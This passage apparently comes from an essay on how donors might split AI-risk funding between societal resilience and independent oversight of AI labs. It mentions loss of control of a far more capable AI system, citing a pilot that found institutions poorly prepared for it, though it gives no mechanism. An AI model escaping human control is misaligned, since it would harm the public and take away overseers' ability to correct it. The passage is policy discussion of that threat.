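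A funder that keeps hedging risks dividing its money among so many projects that none gets enough to finish. It could guard against this by choosing two or three gaps that nobody else is likely to fill, such as benchtop synthesizers or specialists for small utilities, and funding work on each until it meets a target.

### The case for no shift

Donors who worry mainly about loss of control have the best reason to keep funding lab oversight, since outside defences may do little against a far more capable system. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for a loss of control. That suggests the larger gap is in preparing for loss of control, which resilience grants usually neglect.

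Resilience also has more potential funders. Water customers, hospitals, software companies and health departments have their own reasons to pay for it, while few people outside philanthropy will pay for testers who are independent of both developers and governments. A $10 million grant could support a large part of that independent testing. But if developers deny the testers real access, or ignore what they find, the same $10 million would do more good at the water utilities.
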